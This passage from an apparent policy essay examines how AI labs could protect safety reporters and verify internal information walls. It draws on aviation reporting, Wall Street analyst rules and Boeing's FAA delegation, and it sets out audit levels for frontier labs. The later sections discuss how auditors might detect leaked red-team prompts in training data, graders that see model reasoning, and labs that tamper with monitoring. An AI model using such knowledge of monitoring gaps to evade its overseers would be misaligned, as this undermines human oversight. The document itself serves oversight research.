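American aviation guards against powerful insiders by keeping reporters' names outside the organisations that might want them. In 1975 the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started collecting pilots' reports of their own mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so the FAA soon handed the job to the space agency NASA, which has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

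NASA's aviation reporting system is confidential at first and becomes anonymous later. A pilot puts her name and contact details on a strip attached to her report. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone her with questions. They then return the strip, stamped to show when she filed, and keep no copy of her name. After that, neither the FAA nor her airline can get her name from NASA.

The analysts also make the content less specific by reducing the date to a month and the time to a six-hour block, and by replacing the airline's name with a general description. Because there are thousands of flights a day, this usually leaves many people who could be the reporter.

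Pilots are told that the protection has limits. NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the name still attached. The FAA has agreed not to use other reports to punish pilots, and it will often waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. She can use the returned strip to prove that she did.

NASA says that it has never revealed a reporter's identity in half a century. The record is impressive, but it covers only leaks by NASA. If a captain recognised his co-pilot's account of a bad landing in a published report, NASA would probably not hear of it.

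An AI lab could borrow this idea from aviation by having an outside body receive reports, confirm that the author works at the lab, ask questions and pass on a version without her name. Barclays' chief executive could not have obtained a whistleblower's name from such a body, as long as the bank had no power over it. Removing identifying details would be harder than in aviation, because an airline has hundreds of crews that might have misread the same instruction, while a lab may have only six people who know how it filtered the training data for one model.

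NASA also mostly wants to learn about hazards, which it can do without proving that a particular pilot did anything wrong. Its method would work much better for a report that a test is unreliable than for a report that a named vice-president lied to the board.

### Investigating without a name

If investigators don't know who made a report, they can't easily interview the reporter, judge whether she was in a position to know, or ask whether she has a grudge. Staley believed the letters about his recruit were false and malicious, and people who are unfairly accused have a real interest in answering the accusation. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague, and an employee who removes every detail that might identify her is likely to write a vague report.

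Readers also seem to discount anonymous reports more than the practical difficulties would justify. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes a study of 83 audit committee members, the board members who oversee a company's accounts. They found anonymous allegations less credible and often chose not to investigate them, but committed significant resources when an identical allegation came through a non-anonymous channel. The difference was especially large when an allegation threatened their own reputations. The Journal of Accountancy reports similar findings among 84 senior internal auditors.

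Some companies respond by asking reporters for their names. In Soltes's sample, 13% discouraged anonymity, for example by saying that an anonymous report might be impossible to investigate thoroughly. Companies with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do this. They may have wanted to resolve problems faster, but their staff also had the most to report.

A two-way hotline removes part of the difficulty, because the investigator can ask the reporter questions without knowing their name. OpenAI and Anthropic both use hotlines that accept anonymous reports, and OpenAI says its staff can reply through the Integrity Line without learning who the reporter is. Four companies in Soltes's sample used answering machines or message services, which left no way to question anonymous callers.

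The *Journal of Accountancy* also suggests not telling the committee which complaints were anonymous, which addresses the prejudice. A lab can test itself for the same problem by filing pairs of test reports with the same facts, one anonymous and one under an invented employee's name, and comparing how long each takes and how many people the investigator contacts.

The number of real reports is informative too. Soltes cites NAVEX figures for 2016, when companies received a median of 1.4 reports per 100 employees and 58% of all reports were anonymous. At those rates, a lab with 3,000 staff would get about 42 reports a year, 24 of them anonymous. Most would concern ordinary workplace matters, and AI labs may differ from the companies that NAVEX serves. But if a lab of that size received only two reports in a year, its board should ask whether staff know about the hotline and trust it. The figures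 given to the board also need some care, because a director who reads that one anonymous report came from the four-person team in Zurich has a one-in-four chance of guessing who sent it.

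## Checking that safety reports do not affect pay and performance reviews

Many employees raise safety problems openly, in a meeting or in an email to their manager, so a wall around their pay and reviews has to limit how the manager uses that information. He knows that an employee reported a problem, but the wall requires him to give her the rating she would have got if she had said nothing.

The claim that safety reports do not affect pay and performance reviews is a noninterference claim, and the lab has to settle a few details before anyone can test it. If the lab wants to reward employees who catch serious faults, the claim should say that a report can raise someone's pay but never lower it. The lab also has to say how reviewers should treat the time an employee spends documenting a problem.

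Safety testers need a slightly different rule because writing reports is their job. A red teamer's manager has to judge whether her findings are accurate and clear, but the rule can still bar him from lowering her rating because an accurate finding delayed a release.

### How a report can reach a review

The written review is only one of the decisions that affect an employee's pay, and her manager may not make all the others.

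| Route | How a report can do harm | What the checker asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's memory | He remembers her as difficult when he writes the review | Drafts of the review and his notes from the year |
| Peer feedback | Colleagues whose release slipped give her low marks | Each comment, with its date and the author's project |
| Calibration meeting, in which managers compare ratings and adjust them | A manager who barely knows her says she slows people down | Ratings before and after the meeting, the notes, and a list of who attended |
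| Stock grants and bonuses | A senior manager gives her less than her rating would suggest | Grants set beside ratings |
| Project assignments | Her manager moves her to minor work, so she has less to show | The date of each move and who asked for it |
| Layoff list | Someone ranks her as less essential | The ranking criteria and earlier drafts of the list |

Assignments are easy to overlook because the damage comes before the review. If an employee files a safety report and her manager moves her in April to a project nobody cares about, an honest reviewer may correctly give her a middling rating in December. A checker who starts with the December review will find nothing wrong.

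Bonuses and stock can also be worth far more than salary, so a check of salaries alone can miss most of a person's pay. In *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?*, Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011) studied a large investment bank's pay records for its stock analysts. Bonuses grew from 46% of the analysts' pay in 1990 to 84% in 2002.

### Reading the review files

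The simplest check is to read a sample of reviews, peer comments and calibration notes for traces of a report. Searching for the name of the unsafe system will find explicit mentions, but most traces are probably vaguer, such as "can be negative" or "should pick her battles". Managers also write such things about people who have never reported anything, so the checker needs files from both groups. She removes the names and any mention of a report, shuffles the files, and asks a reader to mark every criticism of someone's attitude. If 12 of 30 reporters' files contain such a criticism, compared with 4 of 30 other files, that is fairly good evidence of a problem. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 2% of the time.

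Rating changes made during calibration deserve particular attention. If a manager proposed a 4 and the employee received a 3 after the meeting, the checker can separately ask each person who attended what happened.

A manager who knows that someone will read the files can leave the safety report out of them. Even an honest file may not show what determines pay. In 2005, the bank that Groysberg and colleagues studied had a booklet for evaluating its analysts, which tracked client and sales staff ratings, marketing, the size of the companies each analyst covered, research activity and stock-picking. Investment banking fees weren't among the categories, and the bank's staff said that earlier years had used similar measures. Yet from 1994 to 2005, analysts earned about 7% more for each million dollars in underwriting fees that the bank received from companies they covered, after allowing for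 other influences on pay. Stock-picking was in the booklet, but it affected pay noticeably only when it brought the analyst public attention.

### Having someone else rate the same work

In the second check, reviewers who don't know about the report rate the employee's work again. The checker gives them her code, documents and experiment results, without the original rating, and asks them to use the lab's normal criteria. They should also rate the work of colleagues who made no report, because they may be stricter or more generous than the original reviewers.

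Suppose 20 reporters got an average of 3.2 out of 5 from their managers and 3.6 from the new reviewers, while 20 colleagues got 3.5 from both. The managers' ratings were lower than the new reviewers' by 0.4 points more for reporters than for colleagues. But two reviewers often disagree about the same work. If the difference between their ratings has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across employees, the 0.4-point gap has a standard error of about 0.25. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 6% of the time, so the result is only suggestive.

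The new reviewers can't see everything that a manager legitimately considers. An engineer may spend much of her week helping others, or may often break her promises, and her code won't clearly show either. In a small field, the reviewers may also recognise her work and already know about the report. And if her manager gave her dull assignments after she made the report, the reviewers will see only that work and agree with his rating.

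In a swap test, the checker writes two versions of an invented review file, identical except that the employee in one has reported a safety problem, and gives each version to half of a group of managers. Any difference between the two halves' average ratings can only come from the report or from chance. But the test only measures how managers rate an invented employee, and they may be more resentful of a real one who has just delayed their release.

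### Comparing reporters with similar colleagues

In the third check, the checker looks at what happened to reporters' ratings and pay, which can reveal harm from any of the routes in the table. For each reporter, she finds colleagues with the same job, level and previous rating, preferably on the same project. She should choose them before seeing anybody's later ratings, or she may be tempted to pick colleagues whose ratings give a clear answer.

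Most labs will have too few reporters for a confident result. Suppose 30% of similar staff get a top rating, and only 3 of 20 reporters do. That is half the normal rate. If reporting made no difference, the probability of 3 or fewer top ratings would be

0.7²⁰ + 20 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁹ + 190 × 0.3² × 0.7¹⁸ + 1,140 × 0.3³ × 0.7¹⁷ = 0.107

or about 11%. A careful checker wouldn't accuse anyone on that basis. If she wants a false-alarm risk of no more than 5%, she has to wait for a result of 2 or fewer, and a real penalty that halves the rate would produce such a result only 40% of the time.

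With 40 reporters, the same proportion would be 6 top ratings, and 6 or fewer would occur by chance only 2.4% of the time. The halved rate would then be reasonably good evidence, though she would still miss a real halving about two times in five.

| Reporters | Top ratings expected | Result that raises the alarm | Chance of an alarm with no penalty | Chance of an alarm if the rate has halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
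| 20 | 6 | 2 or fewer | 4% | 40% |
| 40 | 12 | 6 or fewer | 2% | 61% |
| 85 | 25.5 | 18 or fewer | about 5% | about 95% |

At the hotline rates Soltes cites, a lab with 3,000 staff would receive about 18 named reports a year, most of them about ordinary workplace matters. It would need nearly five years to reach 85 reporters. The lab could also count people who raised concerns in meetings, but only if someone had recorded their names at the time.

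These figures also depend on the checker knowing that the normal rate is exactly 30%. If she estimates it from one matched colleague per reporter, she needs roughly 165 pairs for the same 95%. With five matched colleagues per reporter, she needs about 100 reporters.

### Who chooses to report

Staff who file safety reports aren't a random sample. An engineer with an excellent record may feel safe enough to report when a weaker colleague wouldn't. Suppose 45% of reporters would normally get a top rating, but their managers' resentment cuts this to 30%. If 30% of other staff also get a top rating, comparing the two groups will show no penalty. The comparison can also show a penalty that reporting didn't cause, if people already on bad terms with their manager are more likely to report.

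Comparing different people's pay can be misleading, as the bank's records show. Groysberg and colleagues found that analysts a magazine had named "All-Stars" earned 61% more than their unrated peers, after controlling for other influences. But when they followed the same analyst over time, gaining or losing the title changed pay by only 16%. Much of the 61% gap apparently reflected lasting differences between the analysts.

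The checker should compare each reporter's ratings with those of matched colleagues both before and after the report. There should be no gap in the year before. If reporters were already rated lower then, either the matching is poor or something other than the report was lowering their ratings. This comparison can still mislead, because an engineer may report a problem on a project that is already failing and whose whole team will get poor reviews. In that case, colleagues from the same project are the best comparison.

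The figures also have to include people who have left the company. If five people who filed safety reports get bad ratings and three of them resign, a check of current staff will find only two.

The comparison requires a list of people who filed safety reports, and that list could get them into trouble. Somebody outside their management chain should hold it and publish no results for small teams. The list can't include anyone who reported anonymously, so the check covers only people who were willing to give their names.

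### Stock analysts and the 2003 settlement

The best-documented attempt to stop one group's displeasure from affecting another group's pay comes from Wall Street. A bank's stock analysts tell investors which shares to buy, while its investment bankers earn fees from the companies that issue them. An analyst who recommends selling a company's shares can lose the bankers a client. In the early 2000s, regulators alleged that bankers were evaluating analysts' work and influencing their pay. Ten firms settled in April 2003 and two more in 2004, paying more than $1.4 billion in total, according to *Securities Research* (2012), a review by GAO, the office that audits government programmes for Congress.

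The State of Maine's *Addendum A*, which sets out the settlement's terms for UBS, bars investment bankers from giving any input into analysts' pay or evaluations. Analysts' pay may not depend directly or indirectly on investment-banking results, and a significant part of it must depend on the measurable quality and accuracy of their work. Managers must write down the criteria in advance and record the basis for each pay decision, and a board committee or similar independent group must review the process every year.

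An AI lab could copy most of this. If it wrote down its criteria and recorded a reason for each decision, a checker could compare the two. If a manager gave "collaboration" as the reason for a low bonus and it wasn't among the criteria, the checker would know to ask why the manager used it.

The terms deliberately left one gap by allowing an analyst's pay to depend on the whole firm's results. State regulators, investors and academics told GAO that analysts knew a negative rating could hurt the firm's banking business and therefore their own pay. AI lab employees who own shares in the lab are in a similar position, because filing a safety report that delays an important release could cost them money even if every manager behaves properly.

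### Whether the pay wall worked

Each firm had to hire an independent monitor, whom it couldn't dismiss without the SEC staff's approval. GAO reports that the monitors typically read policies and supporting documents, inspected offices and interviewed staff. All of them concluded that the firms had effective procedures but also recommended improvements.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator, also examined the settlement firms. In 36 examinations from 2005 to 2010, it found three breaches of the rules separating analysts from bankers. In one, a system meant to block electronic messages between the two groups had failed for nearly nine months, a failure the firm itself disclosed. FINRA took action against three firms outside the settlement for letting bankers influence analysts' pay. FINRA and SEC officials cited the small number of cases as evidence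 that the reforms were working. This is weak evidence on its own, because an examiner reviewing files is unlikely to discover that a banker spoke privately to an analyst's boss.

Of six studies in GAO's review that measured optimism in analysts' recommendations, five found that analysts had become less positive, more negative, or both. But the ratio of "buy" to "sell" recommendations, which had reached 35 to 1, had already fallen to 3 to 1 by June 2003, two months after the first ten firms settled, so much of the change must have had other causes, such as the collapse in technology shares.

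A matched comparison deals with this problem better. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) describes a study by Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller, covering 1998 to 2009. They measured how far each analyst's recommendation was above or below the median for everyone covering the same share. They then compared analysts whose bank did business with the company with analysts whose bank didn't. A market crash should affect both groups' views of the same share, so the comparison largely removes its effect.

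At the 12 banks that had settled, the bias in favour of clients fell by as much as 81%. It remained strong at other banks, even though new industry rules also barred them from paying analysts for specific banking deals. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller think that the investigation and punishment gave the settling banks more to lose from biased research. The rules on pay, the fines, the separate offices and the bad publicity all arrived together, so the study can't separate their effects. Still, it suggests that a written rule has little effect if managers don't expect anyone to enforce it.

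The bias that remained at the settling banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while newly hired analysts showed none. If a lab introduces a rule on safety reports, managers who learned to write reviews under the old system might likewise be the slowest to change.

Findings on the other banks differ. In a study that GAO reviewed, Ohad Kadan and colleagues found that the excess of "buy" recommendations for clients largely disappeared after the reforms. But they looked only at recent underwriting, and their data ended in 2004. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller also counted debt issues and merger advice and had five more years of data, so their result is probably the better guide, at least to the longer term.

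Ten years after the settlement, Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) surveyed 365 analysts for *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*. The analysts thought an unfavourable forecast or recommendation was unlikely to lead to lower pay. But 24% of those asked had felt pressure from research managers to raise a recommendation, and 15% to lower one. TheCorporateCounsel (2013) noted that in the same survey, 44% called their success at generating underwriting business or trading commissions very important to their pay. The rules were meant to stop underwriting business, but not commissions, from affecting pay. The question combined the two, so the answer doesn't show that firms were breaking the rules. A lab that surveys its staff should ask about each influence on pay separately.

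The reforms may also have driven good people away. According to the Rotman School of Management, the departure rate of star analysts at investment banks rose from 5.1% to 11.8% after the reforms, while the rate at other firms didn't change. Investors also received worse information. Part of the reason may be that the banks could no longer pay stars out of banking fees. That reason wouldn't apply to a rule that only keeps safety reports out of reviews.

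### The Toys "R" Us offering

In 2010 the retailer Toys "R" Us planned to sell shares to the public and invited ten firms to compete for the work. The company's managers and owners asked each firm's analyst to present to them separately, to find out whether the analyst's view of the company's value matched the bankers'. Each firm understood that the presentation would affect whether it got the job. In December 2014, FINRA fined the ten firms a total of $43.5 million for using analysts to solicit business and offering favourable coverage. The firms neither admitted nor denied the charges, and the share sale never took place.

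Seven of the ten had also been part of the 2003 and 2004 settlements. The law firm Davis Polk points out in *FINRA Settles with Wall Street Banks* (2014) that the rules generally prohibited analysts from attending the bankers' pitch meetings, and that none did. A checker who looked only for analysts at those meetings would have found none.

The pressure in this case came from the customer. The case wasn't about pay, and nothing in FINRA's announcement suggests that bankers had any say in the analysts' bonuses. In an AI lab, a manager could keep a safety report out of an employee's review, but a large client or another department could still refuse to work with that employee again, which would hurt her next review just as much.

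The settlement's remaining terms have ended. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) announced the agency's consent in December 2025, and a court approved the change. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected, particularly to the loss of a rule requiring a chaperone when analysts and bankers talk. FINRA's chief executive, Cook, replied in *Time to Move On* that FINRA's current rules still bar bankers from influencing analysts' pay and cover more than 250 other firms. He also noted, correctly, that the settlement hadn't prevented the Toys "R" Us case, but the predecessors of the current rules hadn't prevented it either.

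### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets more than 1,000 Boeing employees do part of its work, such as approving designs and inspecting aircraft. They are supposed to do this work independently of Boeing, but Boeing pays them, and rejecting a design can cost the company a lot of money.

After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered a review by outside experts and FAA staff. The panel began work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and its unions, and held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each. Some Boeing employees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have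 made them more guarded. The panel had signed confidentiality agreements, so outsiders can't see most of the documents behind its conclusions.

Boeing had already reorganised the unit to separate it from the designers. The panel found that this had reduced but not removed the opportunities for retaliation, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". (A furlough is a temporary layoff.) The supervisor who decided an engineer's pay could also take part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work on the regulator's behalf. Elsewhere in the company, managers might have to investigate safety reports from staff whose reviews, pay and promotions they controlled.

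Some Boeing engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones, despite what the organisation chart showed. A checker should therefore ask employees who actually decides their ratings. Other engineers described changes in their assignments that they hadn't asked for. When the panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working, the company provided none.

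ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that some employees told the panel they had missed an expected raise after raising a safety concern. Boeing said that it strictly prohibits retaliation. An employee can miss an expected raise for many reasons, so either side could be right about any particular case. The panel's report doesn't compare the pay of employees who raised concerns with that of similar colleagues, though with more than 1,000 people in the unit, Boeing might well have enough data to do so. The panel mostly carried out a design test, which showed that a supervisor could punish an engineer through her pay and that some engineers believed this had happened.

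The panel also looked at executives' incentives. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022, so they had a stronger financial reason to care about other things, whatever the company's policy said.

The panel recommended an investigation process independent enough for staff to trust, and asked Boeing and the FAA to consider keeping company supervisors out of the yearly audits. It gave Boeing six months to produce a plan, which the head of the FAA cut to 90 days, according to a senator's remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) said in September that the agency agreed with all 53 recommendations and was tracking each one. Agreeing to a recommendation doesn't show that anyone's pay is safer. To show that, Boeing or the FAA would have to repeat the interviews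 or, better, publish the pay comparison.

### Disputed cases at AI labs

Employees rarely publish their performance reviews, so the public cases at AI companies mostly concern people who left. In notes that run to November 2025, the Future of Life Institute lists no newly reported retaliation at OpenAI or Anthropic since its previous edition that summer. That finding covers only a few months and only incidents that became public.

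Several of the disputes it does list are not about AI safety. A former Google Cloud director sued in November 2025, claiming his supervisor had blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor's misconduct. Google had not responded to a request for comment. A former Facebook policy director faces fines of $50,000 for each breach of an order against disparaging Meta, according to a British member of parliament. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily.

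In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that, under OpenAI's exit papers, departing staff could lose their vested equity if they didn't promise not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but that the provision should never have been in the documents. Even if no equity was ever taken back, the threat could have kept people quiet, and a comparison of what critics and other leavers received would show no difference. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024.

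Google and Timnit Gebru disagree about whether she resigned or the company fired her. Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI and had written a paper with colleagues on the risks of large language models. In late 2020, Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google told her it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant research and didn't meet the company's standard for publication. A checker who counted only dismissals would miss this case if the personnel file recorded a resignation, which is another reason to include everyone who left.

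Leopold Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI over whether a security memo contributed to his firing comes closest to the question a checker wants to answer. He worked on the team responsible for controlling very capable future models, and had written a memo, which he shared with board members, warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. In an interview that June, he said the company had accused him of leaking because he had sent a document about safety planning to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive from it, and that OpenAI had told him the memo was the reason he was being fired and not just warned. An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation".

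Aschenbrenner's account implies that OpenAI would not have fired him without the memo, even if sharing the document broke a rule, while OpenAI's implies that it would have fired him anyway. To help settle this, a checker could search the company's disciplinary records for other employees who had sent similar documents to outsiders but had never complained about security, and see how many OpenAI fired and how many it only warned. There may be only two or three such employees, so the answer could easily remain uncertain. Emails written before the decision would probably be better evidence, particularly if an early draft of the reasons mentioned the memo and the final version didn't.

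## Who can verify a wall and what access they need

Labs hold most of the evidence about their own walls, including access logs, the text that graders received and the notes behind a low performance rating. For example, the emails that might settle why OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner are on OpenAI's computers. How much a checker can establish therefore depends heavily on what the lab chooses, or is legally required, to show her.

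| Checker | Tests they can run | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Compare the written rule with daily practice | What their jobs already give them, and protection if they report a leak |
| Internal audit | Nearly all of them, from permissions reports to pay comparisons | Accounts, logs, training records and personnel files, with the board's permission for surprise checks |
| Board of directors | Question managers about past leaks, order a drill | Full audit reports and private meetings with the auditors |
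| Hired auditors | Sample graders' inputs, training files and access logs | A contract that lets them choose the samples, and a secure place to read them |
| Evaluation groups | Compare withheld prompts with fresh ones, search a model's output for canaries | The old and new models, under settings that stop the lab from keeping the prompts |
| Regulators | Compare a company's statements with its records | Legal power to demand the records, and staff who understand them |
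| Courts | Examine emails and question witnesses under oath | A lawsuit that gets far enough for a judge to order this |
| Readers of public documents | Compare wording between documents and over time | Saved copies and published court filings |

Employees see more of daily practice than auditors do, but an engineer who tries to open locked folders on her own may be suspected of stealing data. She can run the same test safely if internal audit asks her to. Courts can get evidence that a lab wouldn't volunteer, but a case may take years and end without settling the question, as the lawsuit over Virtu's allegedly false statements did.

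### Internal audit

An internal audit function is a group inside a company that checks whether the company's controls work. It reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Banks and listed companies generally have one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain how an AI lab could set one up. They draw on auditing standards and other industries' experience, and haven't tried the design in a lab.

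The chief audit executive, who heads the audit function, ranks the company's risks and proposes a plan for roughly the next 12 months, which the board approves. If the plan includes the wall around red-team prompts, the auditors need four kinds of information. Organisation charts and policies show who reports to whom and what the rule is. System documents and written procedures show how the lab intends to enforce the rule. Interviews and incident records show what people do in practice, and logs, code and training data show what the software did.

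With only the charts, policies and procedures, the auditors can run a design test but not an operating test. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident-handling procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers exploited them in 2017. They write that if a lab withholds technical records, its auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

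The lab can employ the auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Its own staff can read secret material without it leaving the lab, but outsiders may not trust the company to audit itself. A former red teamer might also audit a wall that she helped to build. An outside firm looks more independent but knows less about the systems and has to be given more secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in specialists. For the wall between graders and reasoning, an outside specialist could choose which episodes to inspect, and an internal auditor could retrieve them and watch the specialist read them on the lab's premises.

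Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, which is probably not often enough for this wall. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a lab could release three between audits. They suggest unscheduled reviews lasting six to eight weeks after an incident, and automatic checks for controls that change quickly. A tripwire on the graders' inputs is one such check.

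The board's role matters most when the auditors find something embarrassing. If they report a leak to the vice-president who runs both teams, she can decide not to tell anyone else. Having the auditors report directly to the board makes that harder, though it won't help much if the directors never ask questions.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Outside auditors can reach very different conclusions depending on their access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. They designed the levels for a company's safety and security as a whole, but the last two columns of the table apply them to information walls, based on the access auditors get at each level.

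| Level | Length and rough cost | What it could confirm | What it could not confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | A separate reporting line, and some effects of leaked test prompts on scores | Who can open the prompts, what graders receive, how managers set pay |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | That a wall held in the files, logs and training data the auditors sampled | That it held elsewhere, or that nobody hid a leak |
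| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Limits on access, and walls in software, across the whole lab | That nobody tampered with the monitoring or passed on prompts in conversation |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same walls, even if the lab is trying to cheat | What people say in private, or a manager's real reason for a low rating |

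Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI models, which would presumably get more work if auditing became common. This is a reason to treat their enthusiasm for auditing with some care, though it doesn't affect the definitions.

At AAL-1, the auditors can question several versions of a model, read its chain of thought and see the probabilities it gives to words. That is enough to compare withheld prompts with fresh ones, or to test whether a model recognises a canary. They also interview key staff about the reporting structure. But they rely on the company's written statements about what happened in training. Anthropic believed several times that it had removed nearly every source of leaked reasoning, so its staff could have signed such a statement in good faith and been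 wrong.

AAL-2 adds interviews across several departments, samples of training logs, parts of the training data and records of decisions. These auditors could read a grader's inputs themselves. They would also confirm that the model they tested is the one the company has released. But if one of a lab's 1,000 training environments exposes the reasoning and the auditors inspect 300 at random, they have a 70% chance of missing it.

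At AAL-3, the auditors can examine any system or decision, and they stay for years. They could take a new episode from every environment each time an engineer changed the grading code, and search all the training data for canaries. If the audit's scope included pay, they could also compare the pay of people who filed safety reports with that of similar colleagues. Brundage and colleagues give them continuous access to internal messages about safety. An auditor who reads those messages may work out who made an anonymous report, so the wall that hides reporters' identities has to apply to auditors too.

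AAL-4 is for situations in which the company may be trying to deceive its auditors. It includes several independent audit teams, logs that reveal any tampering, inspections at short notice and rewards for whistleblowers. The auditors also account for the lab's computing power, to find training runs that it hasn't disclosed. This accounting would catch a lab that secretly trained a copy of its model on the red team's prompts, but the auditors would depend on whistleblowers to catch a developer who heard about a prompt at lunch and wrote 50 similar examples for an ordinary training run.

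An audit can also mislead readers about the company even when it is right about the model it covers. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this mistake "portfolio blindness". Suppose the wall holds for a lab's main model, but another team trains a smaller model on the red team's prompts. If the lab later trains the main model on the smaller model's answers, auditors who examine only the main model will miss the leak.

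In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 audits were already possible and AAL-2 audits would be possible by the middle of the year with some investment. They estimated that AAL-3 would become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were uncertain and depended on serious investment beginning soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Neither level would give much protection against a lab that set out to deceive its auditors.

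A short audit can be worthwhile if the auditors have good access. METR reported in October 2026 that, after three weeks of deep access at OpenAI, it had found gaps in what the company monitored.

### Independence and the auditor's own wall

A lead auditor shouldn't own shares in the lab, and her fee shouldn't depend on what she finds. Brundage and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because she may still hope the lab will hire her again. They want the industry to find ways of paying auditors that don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they recommend public lists of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a lab.

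Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. An AI auditor would find it hard to stay under these limits. If it worked only for six large labs and earned the same from each, each lab would supply almost 17% of its fees. The auditor could take on other clients, or regulators could set a higher limit, which Brundage and colleagues think may be necessary.

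Few people understand frontier training well, and many of them own shares in the labs. Brundage and colleagues would let shareholders do narrow technical work on an audit if they disclose their holdings, but would not let them lead it. In an audit of a wall, a former engineer who owns shares could explain how the grading software works, while someone without shares decides what counts as a leak.

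An auditor who checks a wall usually has to see both sides of it, so she can leak information herself. Like the risk managers in the German bank study, she may know the secret and talk to people who shouldn't know it. For example, if she asks a developer why he added role-play data about nurses, she reveals something about the red team's prompts. She can reduce this risk by asking about all the data he added that month and keeping prompts out of her notes.

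Auditors who work for several labs could also carry secrets from one to another. Companies planning a merger handle a similar problem with a "clean team", whose members can read the other company's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict. An audit firm could give each lab a separate team, much as a bank separates its advisers from its traders. The labs would then have to ask how the firm checks its own information walls.

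### Announced and surprise checks

An administrator who knows the date of a permissions check can correct the permissions the night before. Unannounced checks make this harder, but a single check may fall on a day when the permissions are correct. If repeated mistakes leave a folder open to developers on one day in ten, a check on a random day has a 10% chance of finding it open. Twelve such checks have a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of finding it open at least once.

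Brundage and colleagues include short-notice inspections only at AAL-4, where auditors may visit buildings and interview staff without much warning. A permissions report takes much less organising, so a lab could allow surprise checks of its folder permissions long before it was ready for surprise visits and interviews. The contract should provide for these checks and name one or two people who can give the auditor access without telling the teams.

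Surprise also matters for the drill in which an executive asks security staff to identify an anonymous reporter, and for test reports to a hotline. It makes less sense for a pay comparison, because someone has to assemble years of personnel records and choose the matched colleagues. Interviews usually need appointments, but the auditor can still choose whom to interview and ask those people whether anyone has told them what to say, as some Boeing employees said the company's lawyers had done.

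### What the labs want to limit

The labs have published their own account of outside testing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments can, where appropriate, complement a company's internal work but not replace it. Assessors can check the lab's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise that the lab lacks.

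The Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary" and to show beforehand that they can protect it. Its members have good reason to be cautious, because a description of a model's safeguards could help an attacker get round them, and rerunning a lab's tests takes time and computing power. The Forum also says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that a lab's own staff know its systems well. An outsider could easily inspect the wrong version of a grader and find nothing.

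The minimum access an auditor needs depends on the claim she is checking. She needs only one document to check whether a policy forbids graders to read a model's reasoning, but she needs inputs from every environment to check that no grader ever read it. She and the lab should agree on the claim first, then work out what access it requires. If the lab refuses that access, it should make a weaker claim.

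The Frontier Model Forum warns that documents describe a system's intended design and may not show how it performs under stress, which is one of the better arguments for deeper access. Its report covers assessments of models and expressly excludes broader auditing and checks of legal compliance, so it would be unfair to quote it as the labs' final position on auditing a wall.

Some tests can satisfy both the auditor and the lab. The auditor could write a program that searches the training data for red-team prompts, and the lab could run it on its own computers and give her only the matches. She would still have to confirm that the program had searched all the data. A secure enclave, like the one in the double-blind pilot, might eventually let her confirm this without reading the files.

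### Who decides what the public sees

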